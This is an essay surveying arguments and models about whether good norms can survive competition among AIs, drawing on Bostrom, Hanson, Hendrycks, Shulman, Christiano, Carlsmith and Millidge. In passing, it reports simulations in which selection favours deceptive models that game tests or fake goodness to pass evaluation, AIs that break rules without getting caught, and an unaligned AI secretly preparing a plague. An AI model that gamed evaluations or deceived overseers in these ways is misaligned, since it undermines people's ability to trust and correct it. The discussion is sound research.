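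The more of their growth norm-keepers give up, the faster their share of resources shrinks. Suppose that they hold 99 per cent of the world's resources and spend 2 per cent of their growth on others. If everyone else grows at a rate *g*, norm-keepers grow at 0.98*g*. The ratio between the two groups' resources starts at 99 and falls to 99*e*<sup>−0.02*gt*</sup> after *t* years. The shares are equal when *t* = ln(99)/(0.02*g*), which is about 2,300 years if *g* is 10 per cent a year and about 230 years if it is 100 per cent. After twice that time, the norm-keepers' share has fallen to 1 per cent.

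Catching up requires an enormous amount of growth, even though these times are short on a cosmic scale. If norms reduce a group's growth rate by a fraction *c*, the group without them has to multiply its resources by 99<sup>1/*c*</sup> to catch up, however fast or slowly it grows.

| Share of growth spent on others | Years to equal shares at *g* = 10% | Years to equal shares at *g* = 100% | Growth the other group needs |
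|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,300 | 230 | 10<sup>100</sup>-fold |
| 10% | 460 | 46 | 10<sup>20</sup>-fold |
| 50% | 92 | 9 | 10,000-fold |

The observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. If wealth needs matter, expansion would stop long before a 2 per cent handicap made the AIs that keep their norms a minority, but a 50 per cent handicap could do so within the solar system.

Selection continues after expansion stops, however. In a Malthusian population of constant size, minds still close down and copies of others replace them. Then *g* measures how fast a type makes copies, not how fast the whole population grows, and limits on matter no longer protect the norm-keepers. If the copying rate would double the population every ten days without deaths, a 2 per cent handicap would cut the norm-keepers' share from 99 to 49.5 per cent in about nine years. So norms that impose only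 a small handicap are fairly safe while there is plenty of room to grow, but become vulnerable once there is none.

The model treats generosity as pure loss, although other agents may reward it, and does not allow norm-keepers to save now and spend later. It also leaves out theft, fighting, changes of allegiance and new laws. Finally, it assumes that norm-keepers carry on as before while they fall behind. Bostrom points out that powers which foresee being outcompeted may cut back on worthwhile activities immediately, in which case the damage would come long before differences in growth rates alone caused any.

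### The race for unclaimed space

An AI that wants its values to last has two obvious strategies. It can copy itself to protect those values from accidents, or expand to get the resources its copies need. AIs with good norms can do both, but a trillion faithful copies may still be a negligible share of a much larger population, and in a race for new territory, even a small delay can mean losing all the unclaimed territory.

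Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models such a race. Colonists send out "seeds" that land at "oases" such as stars, grow there, and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each belongs to whoever arrives first. If a colony has gathered resources *R* by the time it launches, each seed uses *C* of them, and one seed in *A* survives the trip, the colony founds *G* = *R*/(*CA*) new colonies on average. If each jump covers a distance *x* and the time from one landing to the next is *T*, the colonists advance at a speed of *x*/*T*.

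Hanson finds that colonists at the frontier will move at the highest speed that still leaves each colony with one successor (the largest *x*/*T* for which *G* is at least 1). If frontier colonies left two successors each, some could get ahead by launching a little earlier with fewer seeds, and their descendants would become the new frontier. This continues until frontier colonies leave only one successor each and have no more growth to trade for speed.

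Colonists with interests besides expansion would fall behind. Suppose two groups travel at half the speed of light in jumps of ten light years, so each jump takes twenty years. One group spends ten years at each star preparing its seeds. The other spends fifteen because it also builds something worth living in. The first group covers a thousand light years in 3,000 years and the second in 3,500, so the slower group finds the best sites taken along any route they share.

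Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He was trying to explain why astronomers see no aliens, and his argument rests on strong assumptions. It requires that colonists' values vary or mutate enough, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to determine who leads it. He admits that he largely ignored slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who might live on what the first wave left behind. Colonists who kept their original norms could be among them, though they would have poorer resources.

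Property rights would change the result, but someone would have to enforce them. In an email headed *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson argued that rights would slow colonisation, so anyone who broke the rules could get ahead, and that the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Wei Dai, his correspondent, thought that other colonists in the same area would have to enforce the rights. Dai also suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but said that it would take a model to tell. In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the kind of colonist that prevails depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

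### The argument applied to AI companies

Bostrom and Hanson were writing about a distant future. A few months after the release of ChatGPT, Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection was likely to shape AI development much sooner, through competition between companies and between militaries. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others, but it does not require genes. Web browsers evolved in this loose sense when competitors copied the Chrome features that attracted users.

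Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent to spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. Lions that kill another male's cubs, for example, don't do so with the intention of spreading their genes. Among AIs, he expects an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" to do better than one with the rule "never break the law", because it has all the same options and more. AIs that modify their own code could also pass through many generations in a day, whereas human evolution takes millennia.

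Hendrycks's historical evidence is weaker. He observes that Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect, while the deep-learning systems that replaced such programs are much harder to understand. This example shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that competition makes AIs' norms worse, because Deep Blue had no norms.

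In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give selection a smaller role, as one of seven factors that can make groups of AIs fail. In their account, selection happens through training and through the choices of people who deploy and use AIs, so it can begin well before any AI reproduces by itself. They recommend simulating these pressures and testing agents against a varied set of others. They also warn that AIs can pick up undesirable dispositions from human data. If so, some of the norms that competition might wear down would not be worth keeping.

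### Whether unwanted variants can be kept out

Selection needs variation, so it could not operate if every AI were an exact copy of one well-behaved system. Bostrom agrees that advanced minds could almost eliminate random copying errors, but he thinks new variants would still arise in other ways. Minds change as they learn, and combinations of modules or enhanced abilities may have effects that nobody predicted. Preventing all of this might require a society that banned experiment and never changed, which he regards as undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late if the original population already contained a few agents determined to multiply, and he is sure that some humans would be such agents if they could upload.

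Different companies and armies want different things from AIs. But a developer can train each new model on human writing and the same written principles as the last one, so norms that an earlier model lost in use can return in its successor. As long as this happens, the damage does not build up over generations as it would in animals. It would build up if AIs trained their own successors, or if developers copied the best-selling rival model, including its weaker norms.

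*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that where alignment gives no advantage, the population drifts towards the least aligned type already present. It can't drift further until someone introduces a worse type or one arises by accident. If the worst AI behaved well nine times out of ten, selection alone wouldn't push the population below that rate. Keeping bad variants rare would therefore help little in the long run, but keeping them out completely would work for as long as anyone could manage it. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) has begun to study such drift in experiments with language-model agents that farm hops and barley and trade them to make beer.

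### Whether humans would do the choosing

*The Selfish Machine*, by philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, objects to a different step in Hendrycks's argument, the comparison with natural selection. It argues that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, and that his argument is not compelling as it stands. For now, people choose which AIs to build and buy. Boudry's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs* argues that animal domestication is a better comparison. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and they could select AIs for helpfulness in the same way, even in a fiercely competitive market.

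There is good reason to doubt that market competition must produce power-hungry machines, because a customer has no use for an assistant that pursues its own survival at the customer's expense. But human choice protects the people making the choice much better than it protects third parties. People have bred dogs to fight, and a company may want an AI that is loyal to the company and ruthless towards everyone else. Its competitors may then feel obliged to buy the same kind.

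Buyers can also select only for what they can observe. Hendrycks notes that appearing useful helps a product spread as much as being useful does. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), most simulated strategies for keeping models aligned ended with deceptive models, which scored highly on tests but had little real value. No single remedy was enough without seriously reducing performance. Combining better evaluators with tests that adapted to the models did work, but this was shown only in simulation.

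Lo and Zhao's model gives some idea of how much careful choice could achieve. An AI either helps humans, giving up a fraction *c* of the resources it could have used to replicate, or keeps everything for itself. Each AI generation has a probability *p* of a failure that hits all the AIs of one family at once, after which humans may help to restore them. Selection eliminates good behaviour if humans help good and bad AIs equally, no matter how much AIs depend on humans. If humans help only the good ones, good behaviour acts as insurance against these failures. In the simplest case, in which humans make no mistakes and AIs cannot restore themselves, selection favours helping humans a fraction *p*/*c* of the time. If the failure risk is 2 per cent and helping uses 5 per cent of the resources, this fraction is 40 per cent.

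That figure falls quickly under less favourable conditions. With the same numbers, the formulas imply that humans must direct their help correctly more than about 78 per cent of the time for selection to favour any good behaviour. Even with perfect judgement, the incentive disappears once the AIs' own capacity for restoration reaches about 41 per cent of what humans can provide. Humans may also stop evaluating AIs, because it takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. Rewards in normal times could make up for this. If they at least matched what AIs lose by helping, selection would favour AIs that helped all the time.

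Severe punishment is a poor substitute for accurate evaluation. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, evaluators misjudge one AI in ten, and genuine good behaviour wins only if a bad verdict cuts an AI's replication by between about 12 and 56 per cent. Selfishness remains the better strategy if the penalty is milder than that. If it is harsher, mistaken verdicts set good AIs back so much that they do worse than AIs that put on a display of goodness, which always passes evaluation.

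Competition may also wear down AIs' norms once humans stop selecting for them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) says that humans will, at least initially, decide which AIs receive computing power, and so which lineages grow. Lo and Zhao calculate what could happen afterwards if nothing continued to reward alignment. If alignment put AIs at a 5 per cent disadvantage in each generation, and fifty AI generations passed in one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to selfish AIs would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value in that time. The 5 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has measured how much good norms disadvantage an AI. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model also omits AIs that coordinate with each other and companies that stand between AIs and the public.

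### Rewarding good norms without a singleton

If societies cannot keep bad variants out, Bostrom's remaining option is to change which variants succeed. Banning outsourcing would be crude, because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to get work done. He prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that these minds always have some way of life in which they are the fittest.

He gives reasons to doubt that free markets and property rights could do this unaided. Powerful agents that care only about growth might steal, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. The values of eudaemonic agents might change over time. And everyone who wants such agents to exist in the far future would benefit from others' efforts to preserve them, so each has little incentive to contribute.

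Strictly enforced property rights would still prevent norm-keepers from being wiped out by theft, so they could live on what they already owned. The rights would not stop the norm-keepers' share from shrinking as others took over unclaimed resources. This protection may be enough for a particular group to survive, but by the reflective standard, most of the value of the future may lie in resources that nobody owns yet.

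A single country could also tax selfish AIs and subsidise good ones. Bostrom objects that selection would then start again between countries. A country that gave up productivity for the sake of good lives would fall behind those that did not, and would eventually have to change its policy or become irrelevant. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because only a singleton has no competitors. The growth calculation suggests that competition could take a very long time to force this choice on a country if the policy slowed its growth only slightly and there were still room to expand. The country could use that time to persuade others to adopt similar rules. It would have much less time if the policy halved its growth.

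Bostrom describes a way for eudaemonic agents to survive even a general war over resources. Alliances in such a war could include both eudaemonic agents and their rivals. If advanced minds could commit themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might strike a favourable bargain with the side that eventually won, and be safe from then on. He thinks creating a singleton directly would be less wasteful and less dangerous, though he grants that it risks permanent tyranny.

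But by his definition, the alliance that wins this war is already a singleton, and so is a widely shared moral code that includes its own enforcement. His claim that only a singleton could protect good norms is therefore partly true by definition. It shows that the protection must leave no gaps where uncooperative agents can grow, but not that one AI has to provide it. Many AIs would meet the same requirement if they jointly enforced a few rules on everyone, including newcomers and colonists.

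## Whether agents with moral aims can match those without

The growth-rate calculation assumed that agents with good norms give up some of their growth every year, but they may not have to. An agent that wants the universe to contain many happy lives could expand as fast as any rival, spending nothing on happiness until there was no territory left to win, and only then start creating happy lives. If good agents can do this, competition need not eliminate their values. This argument is the main reply to Bostrom's pessimism about evolution.

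### Growing first and spending later

Carl Shulman worked out the reply for two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Both spread using self-copying probes, like the seeds in Hanson's model.

Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians' probes would be almost exactly as fast as the Locusts'. Any probe has to carry an AI, star charts and a vast store of technical knowledge. Instructions to create happy lives later might increase this data by one part in a billion, and the data might be a tiny part of the probe's mass. If the instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind after the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years. Accidents such as meteorite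 impacts would make far more difference. The Eudaimonians could simply instruct the probe to obey later messages, so they would not need to know in advance what a good life is.

Even this handicap would be fatal in an endless race, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. But the universe's expansion puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race has to end. As the reachable galaxies fill up, burning resources for extra speed gains less and less, and the Eudaimonians can stop doing it well before the end.

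Hanson accepted the argument, provided that the good agents control a large part of the frontier at the start, compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use a star for their own purposes only after it has fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

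The Eudaimonians must also be able to keep the stars they have won. If defending a star takes everything it produces, they will never have anything left over to spend on their moral aims.

### Stealing a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) generalized the idea. The assumption is that a group of humans could match any strategy an unaligned AI with similar resources might use to influence the long-run future, and gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the humans can decide later what to use it for, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

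A utilitarian who wants to maximise happiness and an AI that wants to maximise paperclips would make the same investments and fight the same wars. They would differ only in what they finally did with the resources.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a type of proof in game theory. The claim is that an equally good strategy is available to both sides from the beginning, and that an aligned AI could find it by the same kind of planning as an unaligned one. This does not involve watching an opponent and copying its moves, which would be too late if the first move were decisive.

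Suppose humans with aligned AIs hold 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds the rest. Jessica Taylor argued that the humans could divide into 99 groups, each as powerful as the AI. If every group does as well as the AI, by symmetry they all have the same expected share of the future, and humans keep 99 per cent on average. The symmetry fails if one side can win with a single surprise attack. An AI that secretly prepared a plague might defeat people who held 99 times its resources, because they wouldn't know they had an enemy.

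Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption might fail and considers AI alignment the most important. If engineers could build very intelligent AIs but could not choose their goals, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who happened to share the goals it ended up with. He concludes that the assumption is not really true but is close enough to be a good guide. He also notes that a majority can often stop a dangerous minority without matching its methods. One reviewer found the list more convincing than the conclusion and thought the assumption mostly false.

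### Temporary and permanent handicaps

Moral aims may slow an agent's growth temporarily or permanently, and these have vastly different effects. For example, a miser, a rescuer and a steady giver could start with equal resources. The miser reinvests everything and doubles his resources every year. The rescuer gives away half of her resources on the first day to end an emergency, then reinvests everything. The steady giver always grows at nine-tenths of the miser's rate because he spends the rest of his growth on others.

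| Years | Rescuer's resources, compared with the miser's | Steady giver's resources, compared with the miser's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 50% | 3% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.1% |

The rescuer never catches up with the miser, but she doesn't fall any further behind. The steady giver does better than the rescuer for ten years, but he keeps losing ground and eventually has almost nothing compared with the miser. If growth stopped after five years and everyone could keep what they had, the steady giver would still have about 71 per cent as much as the miser. So a permanent handicap does little harm if the competition is short, and even in a long competition a large handicap may be tolerable if it is temporary.

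### Whether values and competition decouple

Values and competition would "decouple" if agents could compete equally well whatever their values, so that competition no longer influenced which values controlled the future. The basic argument that this won't happen is that some values make agents more competitive. For example, people who value hard work tend to earn more than people who live for pleasure.

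The counter-argument is that sufficiently sophisticated pleasure-seekers would understand that idleness now means less pleasure later, so they would work as hard as anyone and enjoy themselves once they were rich.

The reply is that agents who want pleasure would have to ensure that whoever owned the money when the race ended still wanted pleasure. An AI might replace itself with a redesigned version many times before then. If it cares what its successors value, it has to check every new design, which can make it grow more slowly than an AI that only wants its successors to be powerful.

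Shulman points out that error correction can guard stored goals against accidents. But a competitor has to keep adopting better designs, and an unfamiliar design may not pursue the old goals even if it contains a perfect copy of them. If each unchecked redesign had a 5 per cent chance of changing an AI's goals, the goals would have about a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty redesigns. An AI that cared about its goals would have to either accept this risk or slow down to reduce it.

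One hope is that future AIs will store their goals in a separate component, which they can leave unchanged while they upgrade everything else. Today's most powerful systems are too messy for this, and even with a separate component, upgrading the rest of the system might change how it interprets those goals.

However, agents that take care to make their successors resemble them will, other things being equal, have more descendants like themselves. Selection may therefore favour an intermediate degree of care, and perhaps less near unclaimed territory, where speed brings the largest rewards.

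How serious the problem is depends on how difficult the checks are, which nobody knows. If they use a billionth of an AI's resources, patience works almost perfectly. If they use a tenth of its growth in every generation, the AI is in the same position as the steady giver. Any agent that cares what its successors value would have this handicap, including the paperclip maximiser, which would have to check that its successors wanted paperclips. Agents that didn't care would win. A singleton would avoid the problem because it could take as long as it liked over each redesign.

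### Carlsmith's versions of the problem

In his July 2025 talk, Carlsmith begins with a vague worry that, because power wins competitions and is not the same as goodness, an agent may become more likely to win whenever it sacrifices some goodness for power. He then separates several problems that people tend to treat as one.

Carlsmith thinks that humans can't compete as workers in the long run, because AIs will do nearly all work more efficiently. But human values could still compete, because a worker can serve someone else's values. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. AIs could work for human values in a similar way, although Carlsmith finds this future strange and open to question.

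Another problem is that good aims may impose extra burdens, which he calls alignment taxes. Some of these come from the difficulty of giving an AI good aims at all. Schaeffer (2025), whose *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* gives notes from a shorter version of the talk, writes that development and deployment may be slower and more expensive. Goodness may also be harder to measure than clicks on an advertisement, for example, and so harder to train for. Other burdens come from the aims themselves, so even with perfect alignment techniques, an AI that refuses to lie would be at a disadvantage against a liar.

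Carlsmith also distinguishes competition that is bad for everyone from competition that good agents lose. In an arms race, both sides would gain from a limit on weapons, so each has a reason to agree to one. He is optimistic that better technology will help with many such agreements. An agreement is much harder to reach when one side is winning because of its values and does not want to stop.

### Locust-like values

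Carlsmith's main example is an agent with locust-like values, which cares only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. The utilitarian and the paperclip maximiser would hate to do this because they want galaxies for other purposes, and they could agree with each other to slow down. Neither could make that agreement with a locust, because it wants to burn galaxies.

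In Shulman's argument, the good civilisation also burns resources to expand faster, as long as this leaves it with more to turn into good lives eventually. So whether locusts would win depends on how much extra speed they gain from burning resources and on whether they could take stars that others already held. Carlsmith says he is no expert on the physics and is surprised by how confident people are that space warfare favours the defender.

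One reader commenting on *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”* put the chance that defenders would have the advantage at about 80 per cent, and concluded that leaving locusts unchecked would lose roughly 20 per cent of the future's value on average. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues that defenders would probably have the advantage, because attackers would have to cross huge distances and a cloud of dust around a star system could destroy anything that arrived at close to the speed of light.

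Another reader objected that the most efficient giant structures in space might be too slow to dodge an attack. Another possible danger is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. The reader who gave the 80 per cent estimate put the chance that advanced agents could cause this at about 40 per cent. All these figures are guesses. Even if they are right, a 20 per cent average loss could mean a one-in-five chance of losing everything, which matters a lot to someone whose priority is avoiding the worst outcomes.

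Carlsmith admits that the example is a bit of a cheat, because he chose the rival's values to rule out agreement. Real competition might never produce a pure locust. He still expects some pressure in that direction, because an agent that comes to value power or growth for its own sake may compete better. But he doubts that agents can be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness, because the winner can depend on the environment, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

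He is also not sure that a world of locusts would be worthless. Locusts that build spaceships and outwit rivals would have to be highly intelligent, and if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. Their world might also be as varied as an ecosystem. He is less hopeful about pleasure, and he doubts that any cooperation they needed would extend to the weak. He compares judging such a world to judging nature, which some people admire and others find appalling. But he thinks unrestrained competition is likely enough to be terrible that we should not simply let it happen.

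### Holding competition back

If agreement with locusts is impossible, the remaining option is to keep them from arising or growing too powerful. A government could forbid people to create agents with locust-like values. More drastically, it could limit reproduction, military power, technological progress or the settlement of space. Carlsmith finds these measures frightening and compares them to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

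He is not sure such control is possible. The authorities would have to foresee new kinds of competition at every level, including among their own subordinates, without stopping all growth and learning. People who call for control usually imagine their favourite version of it, but the version they get may be totalitarian, incompetent or stagnant. He still tentatively concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where locusts are concerned.

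In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives three conditions that could each, in principle, stop competition from pushing the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. He gives the rise of agriculture as one example of a change that competition brought about without anyone choosing it. How much each condition would help depends on why agents with moral aims can't copy their rivals.

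### Values that forbid the winning methods

An AI with an absolute rule against lying cannot commit fraud now, even if it plans to be honest later. An AI that wants to prevent suffering has a similar problem if the quickest way to grow involves creating minds that suffer. Carlsmith notes that the comfort people often take in the success of free societies rests on about a hundred years of evidence and a small sample of possible political systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that countries which protect the environment or digital beings may lower their standards to keep up with those that don't.

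A singleton would not have this handicap, since it would have no rivals that could use the forbidden methods. But an honest AI would still be handicapped in the race to become the singleton.

A treaty banning certain methods would work if others could detect violations and punish them. Such a ban is more promising for weapons factories than for lies. Those who benefit from a method will not give it up voluntarily unless they get something in return. Technology could make a forbidden method useless, as reliable lie detection would do for many frauds, or provide a permitted method that works just as well. It could also produce new methods that only the unscrupulous would use.

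### Values that need spending now

A patient agent can postpone creating happy lives, but not saving someone who will die tonight. Christiano considers an AI that holds 1 per cent of the world's resources and devotes all of them to influencing the future, while humans devote only a tenth of theirs, so that the AI accounts for about 9 per cent of the total effort. He regards this as a one-time advantage, and suggests that the majority might recover some of it by taxing those who save. The advantage is one-time if the humans make one large sacrifice and then invest as the AI does, but if they go on consuming most of what they earn, they will keep falling behind.

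Humans are also fragile, and an AI that protects them has more to defend than one that does not. Christiano thinks that in an extreme case the AI could put people in cold storage and revive them once the danger was over. He says most people would be very unhappy with this, and he considers it very unlikely to be necessary.

A singleton could look after the living for as long as it liked without being overtaken. A treaty could require every power to spend the same share of its income on them, which would leave the balance of power unchanged. Technology might help the most, because economic growth would make the handicap of providing for them temporary. If providing for everyone alive took a tenth of the world's resources today, it would take only a ten-thousandth after the economy had grown a thousandfold, provided that people's needs stayed the same.

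### Extortion

In an ordinary trade, each side offers something the other wants. An extortionist instead threatens to do harm unless the victim meets a demand. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that the line between extortion, trade and legitimate threats such as criminal prosecution can be blurred, but some cases are clear. A group with 1 per cent of the world's power might threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything. Those with the other 99 per cent could not copy this strategy, because they want the world to survive.

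*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that new weapons could benefit callous groups, because a group that values many human lives, including its own members', cannot credibly threaten to end them. To see how large this advantage can be, suppose that an extortionist demands an amount *G*, that the victim gives in with probability *q*, and that the extortionist always carries out the threat if the victim refuses. Carrying it out leaves the extortionist worse off by *c*, which includes any regret about the victims. The threat is worth making if *qG* − (1 − *q*)*c* is positive, that is, if *q* is greater than *c*/(*G* + *c*).

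If the demand is worth 10 and the extortionist would regret the deaths so much that *c* is 100, victims must pay at least 91 per cent of the time for such threats to be worthwhile. If the extortionist is callous and *c* is only 0.1, only one victim in a hundred needs to pay. Digital minds make the problem worse, because an extortionist could create new ones and threaten to torture them. Such a threat would put no pressure on someone who didn't care about strangers, but a great deal on an agent that cared about the welfare of every mind.

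*Factors of extortion scenarios* proposes making threats less attractive by changing each of the conditions that make extortion possible. A singleton could keep dangerous weapons out of its subjects' hands, and no outside power could threaten it. Among competing powers, a treaty banning the weapons would not help against a callous group that refused to sign. But the other powers could agree never to give in to threats, which would reduce *q*, and to punish anyone who carried out a threat, which would increase *c*.

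Better technology could help either a caring agent or an extortionist. The caring agent might use an AI to bind itself to refuse all demands, and prove to everyone that it had done so. The extortionist could use the same technology to prove that it would carry out its threats. The caring agent would be safer if it committed itself first, but it would have to accept the risk that someone might disbelieve or disregard the commitment, and that many people could die as a result.

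## Whether competition would produce moral norms of its own

Bostrom, Hanson and Carlsmith treat competition as something that good norms have to survive. Beren Millidge, by contrast, argued in his December 2025 talk that competition produced human values, so a hard struggle among AIs might produce values that we would recognise.

### Human values as products of competition

Our ancestors, like every other species, evolved in Malthusian conditions. If only a drive to multiply could survive such conditions, nobody today would care about friendship or fairness. Millidge concludes that a model that predicts the loss of all values must be wrong somewhere.

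He thinks that most human drives have a fairly obvious competitive use. Play and curiosity lead animals to try things they would otherwise never learn. Envy makes people resent anyone who grows far more powerful than the rest, which helps a group to stop one member from ignoring everybody else's wishes. Pets show something like affection, so these drives are not peculiar to humans. Millidge even suggests that societies of AIs might reinvent liberalism, because it lets people with different beliefs work together instead of fighting. He notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. (They also had better guns, and they were seldom liberal towards the people they conquered.)

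Bostrom's argument implies that many norms need spare income. Millidge replies that slack, or freedom from selection pressure, mostly lets traits drift at random, which tends to produce strange things that nobody values. That may be true of genes, but people do not use their spare time and money at random. The campaign against slavery, for example, depended on supporters who had time and money to spare.

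Human evolution shows that harsh competition can produce kindness, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens, since natural selection also produced parasites such as tapeworms. Millidge himself says that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions.

### Why one type rarely takes everything

A related fear is that competition would leave only trillions of copies of one supremely efficient AI. Millidge offers plankton as a counterexample. They compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. An organism that spends more energy on defence has less for growth, so none can be best at everything. Each species also creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it.

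Frequency-dependent selection, in which a type loses its advantage as it becomes common, can keep such a mixture stable. Suppose that pairs of AIs keep finding contracts worth 4. Two sharers split a contract evenly. A grabber takes all of it from a sharer, but two grabbers fight, at a total cost of 10, and average −3 each. If a fraction *h* of the population are grabbers, a grabber averages 4 − 7*h* and a sharer 2 − 2*h*. These averages are equal when *h* is 40 per cent. Grabbers do better than sharers below that level and worse above it, so neither type can eliminate the other.

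In this stable mixture everyone averages 1.2, whereas a population of only sharers would average 2. Frequency-dependent selection protects rare types whether they are good or bad, so it is a fair answer to the fear of uniformity, but it does not keep minds conscious or kind. Plankton, for example, are diverse but, as Millidge says, presumably have no values.

### Cooperation backed by retaliation

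Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study the temptation to cheat. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none. An agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish agents who meet only once will both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

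Repetition can change this. Let *w* be the chance that there will be another round, and suppose that each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. An agent that always cooperates expects 3/(1 − *w*) in total. One that defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good if

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If the chance of another round is 90 per cent, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. If the chance is 30 per cent, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, so the threat of retaliation is too weak to sustain cooperation.

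Permanent retaliation is a harsh policy, because a single mistake ends cooperation for good. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made a milder one famous through computer tournaments around 1980. Tit-for-tat begins by cooperating and then copies whatever the other agent did in the previous round. (The published transcript of Millidge's talk has it start by not cooperating. Two agents that followed that version would defect against each other for ever and get 1 a round instead of 3.)

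A milder punishment needs a longer future to be effective. An agent facing tit-for-tat can alternate between defecting and cooperating, collecting 5, then 0, then 5 again, and this beats steady cooperation unless *w* is at least two-thirds. Accidents are also a problem, because if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they then take turns defecting and average 2.5 a round. Millidge therefore recommends a forgiving version, which sometimes overlooks a defection and so lets cooperation resume.

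Repetition makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. In a population where everyone always defects, a single newcomer who cooperates gains nothing by it, however long the game lasts. A few cooperators have to find each other before their strategy can spread.

### Reputation and contests between groups

Retaliation by the victim does not restrain agents that are unlikely to meet again. Martin Nowak, a mathematical biologist, distinguished five mechanisms by which cooperation can evolve: kinship, repeated meetings, reputation, clustering in networks, and competition between groups. He derived a simple rule for each. If a helper loses *c* and the recipient gains *b*, reputation can sustain helping when the chance of knowing the other's reputation is greater than *c*/*b*. For example, if the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 4, agents must know each other's reputations more than a quarter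 of the time.

A population also has to decide what earns a bad reputation. According to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, a reputation-based norm consists of a rule for how to treat others and a rule for updating reputations after they act. The second rule is hard to get right. If refusing to help always damaged an agent's reputation, agents would have a reason not to shun a thief, because doing so would damage their own.

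Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, let such norms evolve in a model with selection both within and between groups. The norm that emerged gives a good reputation to agents who help the good or refuse to help the bad, and a bad reputation to agents who do the opposite. Nobody designed this norm, so the model supports Millidge's claim that competition can generate rules of conduct. But "good" in this model means only that an agent has followed the norm, and an agent who helps an outcast out of pity gets a bad reputation.

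The prisoner's dilemma also shows how contests between groups can favour cooperation. Suppose two groups have a hundred agents each, with 90 cooperators in the first and 10 in the second. Agents meet others of their own group at random, and each then leaves a number of copies equal to its average payoff. The share of cooperators falls from 90 to 84 per cent in the first group and from 10 to 2 per cent in the second. Yet their share of the whole population rises from 50 to 59 per cent, because the first group grows more than twice as fast.

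This gain will last only if successful groups keep splitting and replacing others. Otherwise, defectors would eventually take over the cooperative group too. In Nowak's model, selection favours cooperation only if *b*/*c* is greater than 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the largest size a group can reach and *m* is the number of groups. With a thousand groups of up to fifty agents, the benefit of help needs to be only slightly greater than the helper's loss. With three blocs of up to a million AIs each, it would have to be more than 300,000 times as great. This kind of selection would therefore probably do little to promote cooperation in a world divided among a few huge blocs, although the blocs might still choose to cooperate.

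Nowak's mechanisms support cooperation for bad ends as readily as for good ones. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* considers which of them could explain the cooperation among tumour cells, which harms the body they live in.

### Whether AIs would meet the conditions

Millidge thinks cooperative values need roughly equal power, gains from trade, memory and reputation, communication, and limits on computing power. He adds that cheating must be possible but preventable. The formula for permanent retaliation shows roughly how much some of these conditions matter.

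| Change to the game | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Mutual cooperation is worth 2 a round instead of 3 | 0.75 |
| Retaliation leaves a cheat with 2.5 a round instead of 1 | 0.80 |
| Victims notice only one act of cheating in ten | 0.91 |

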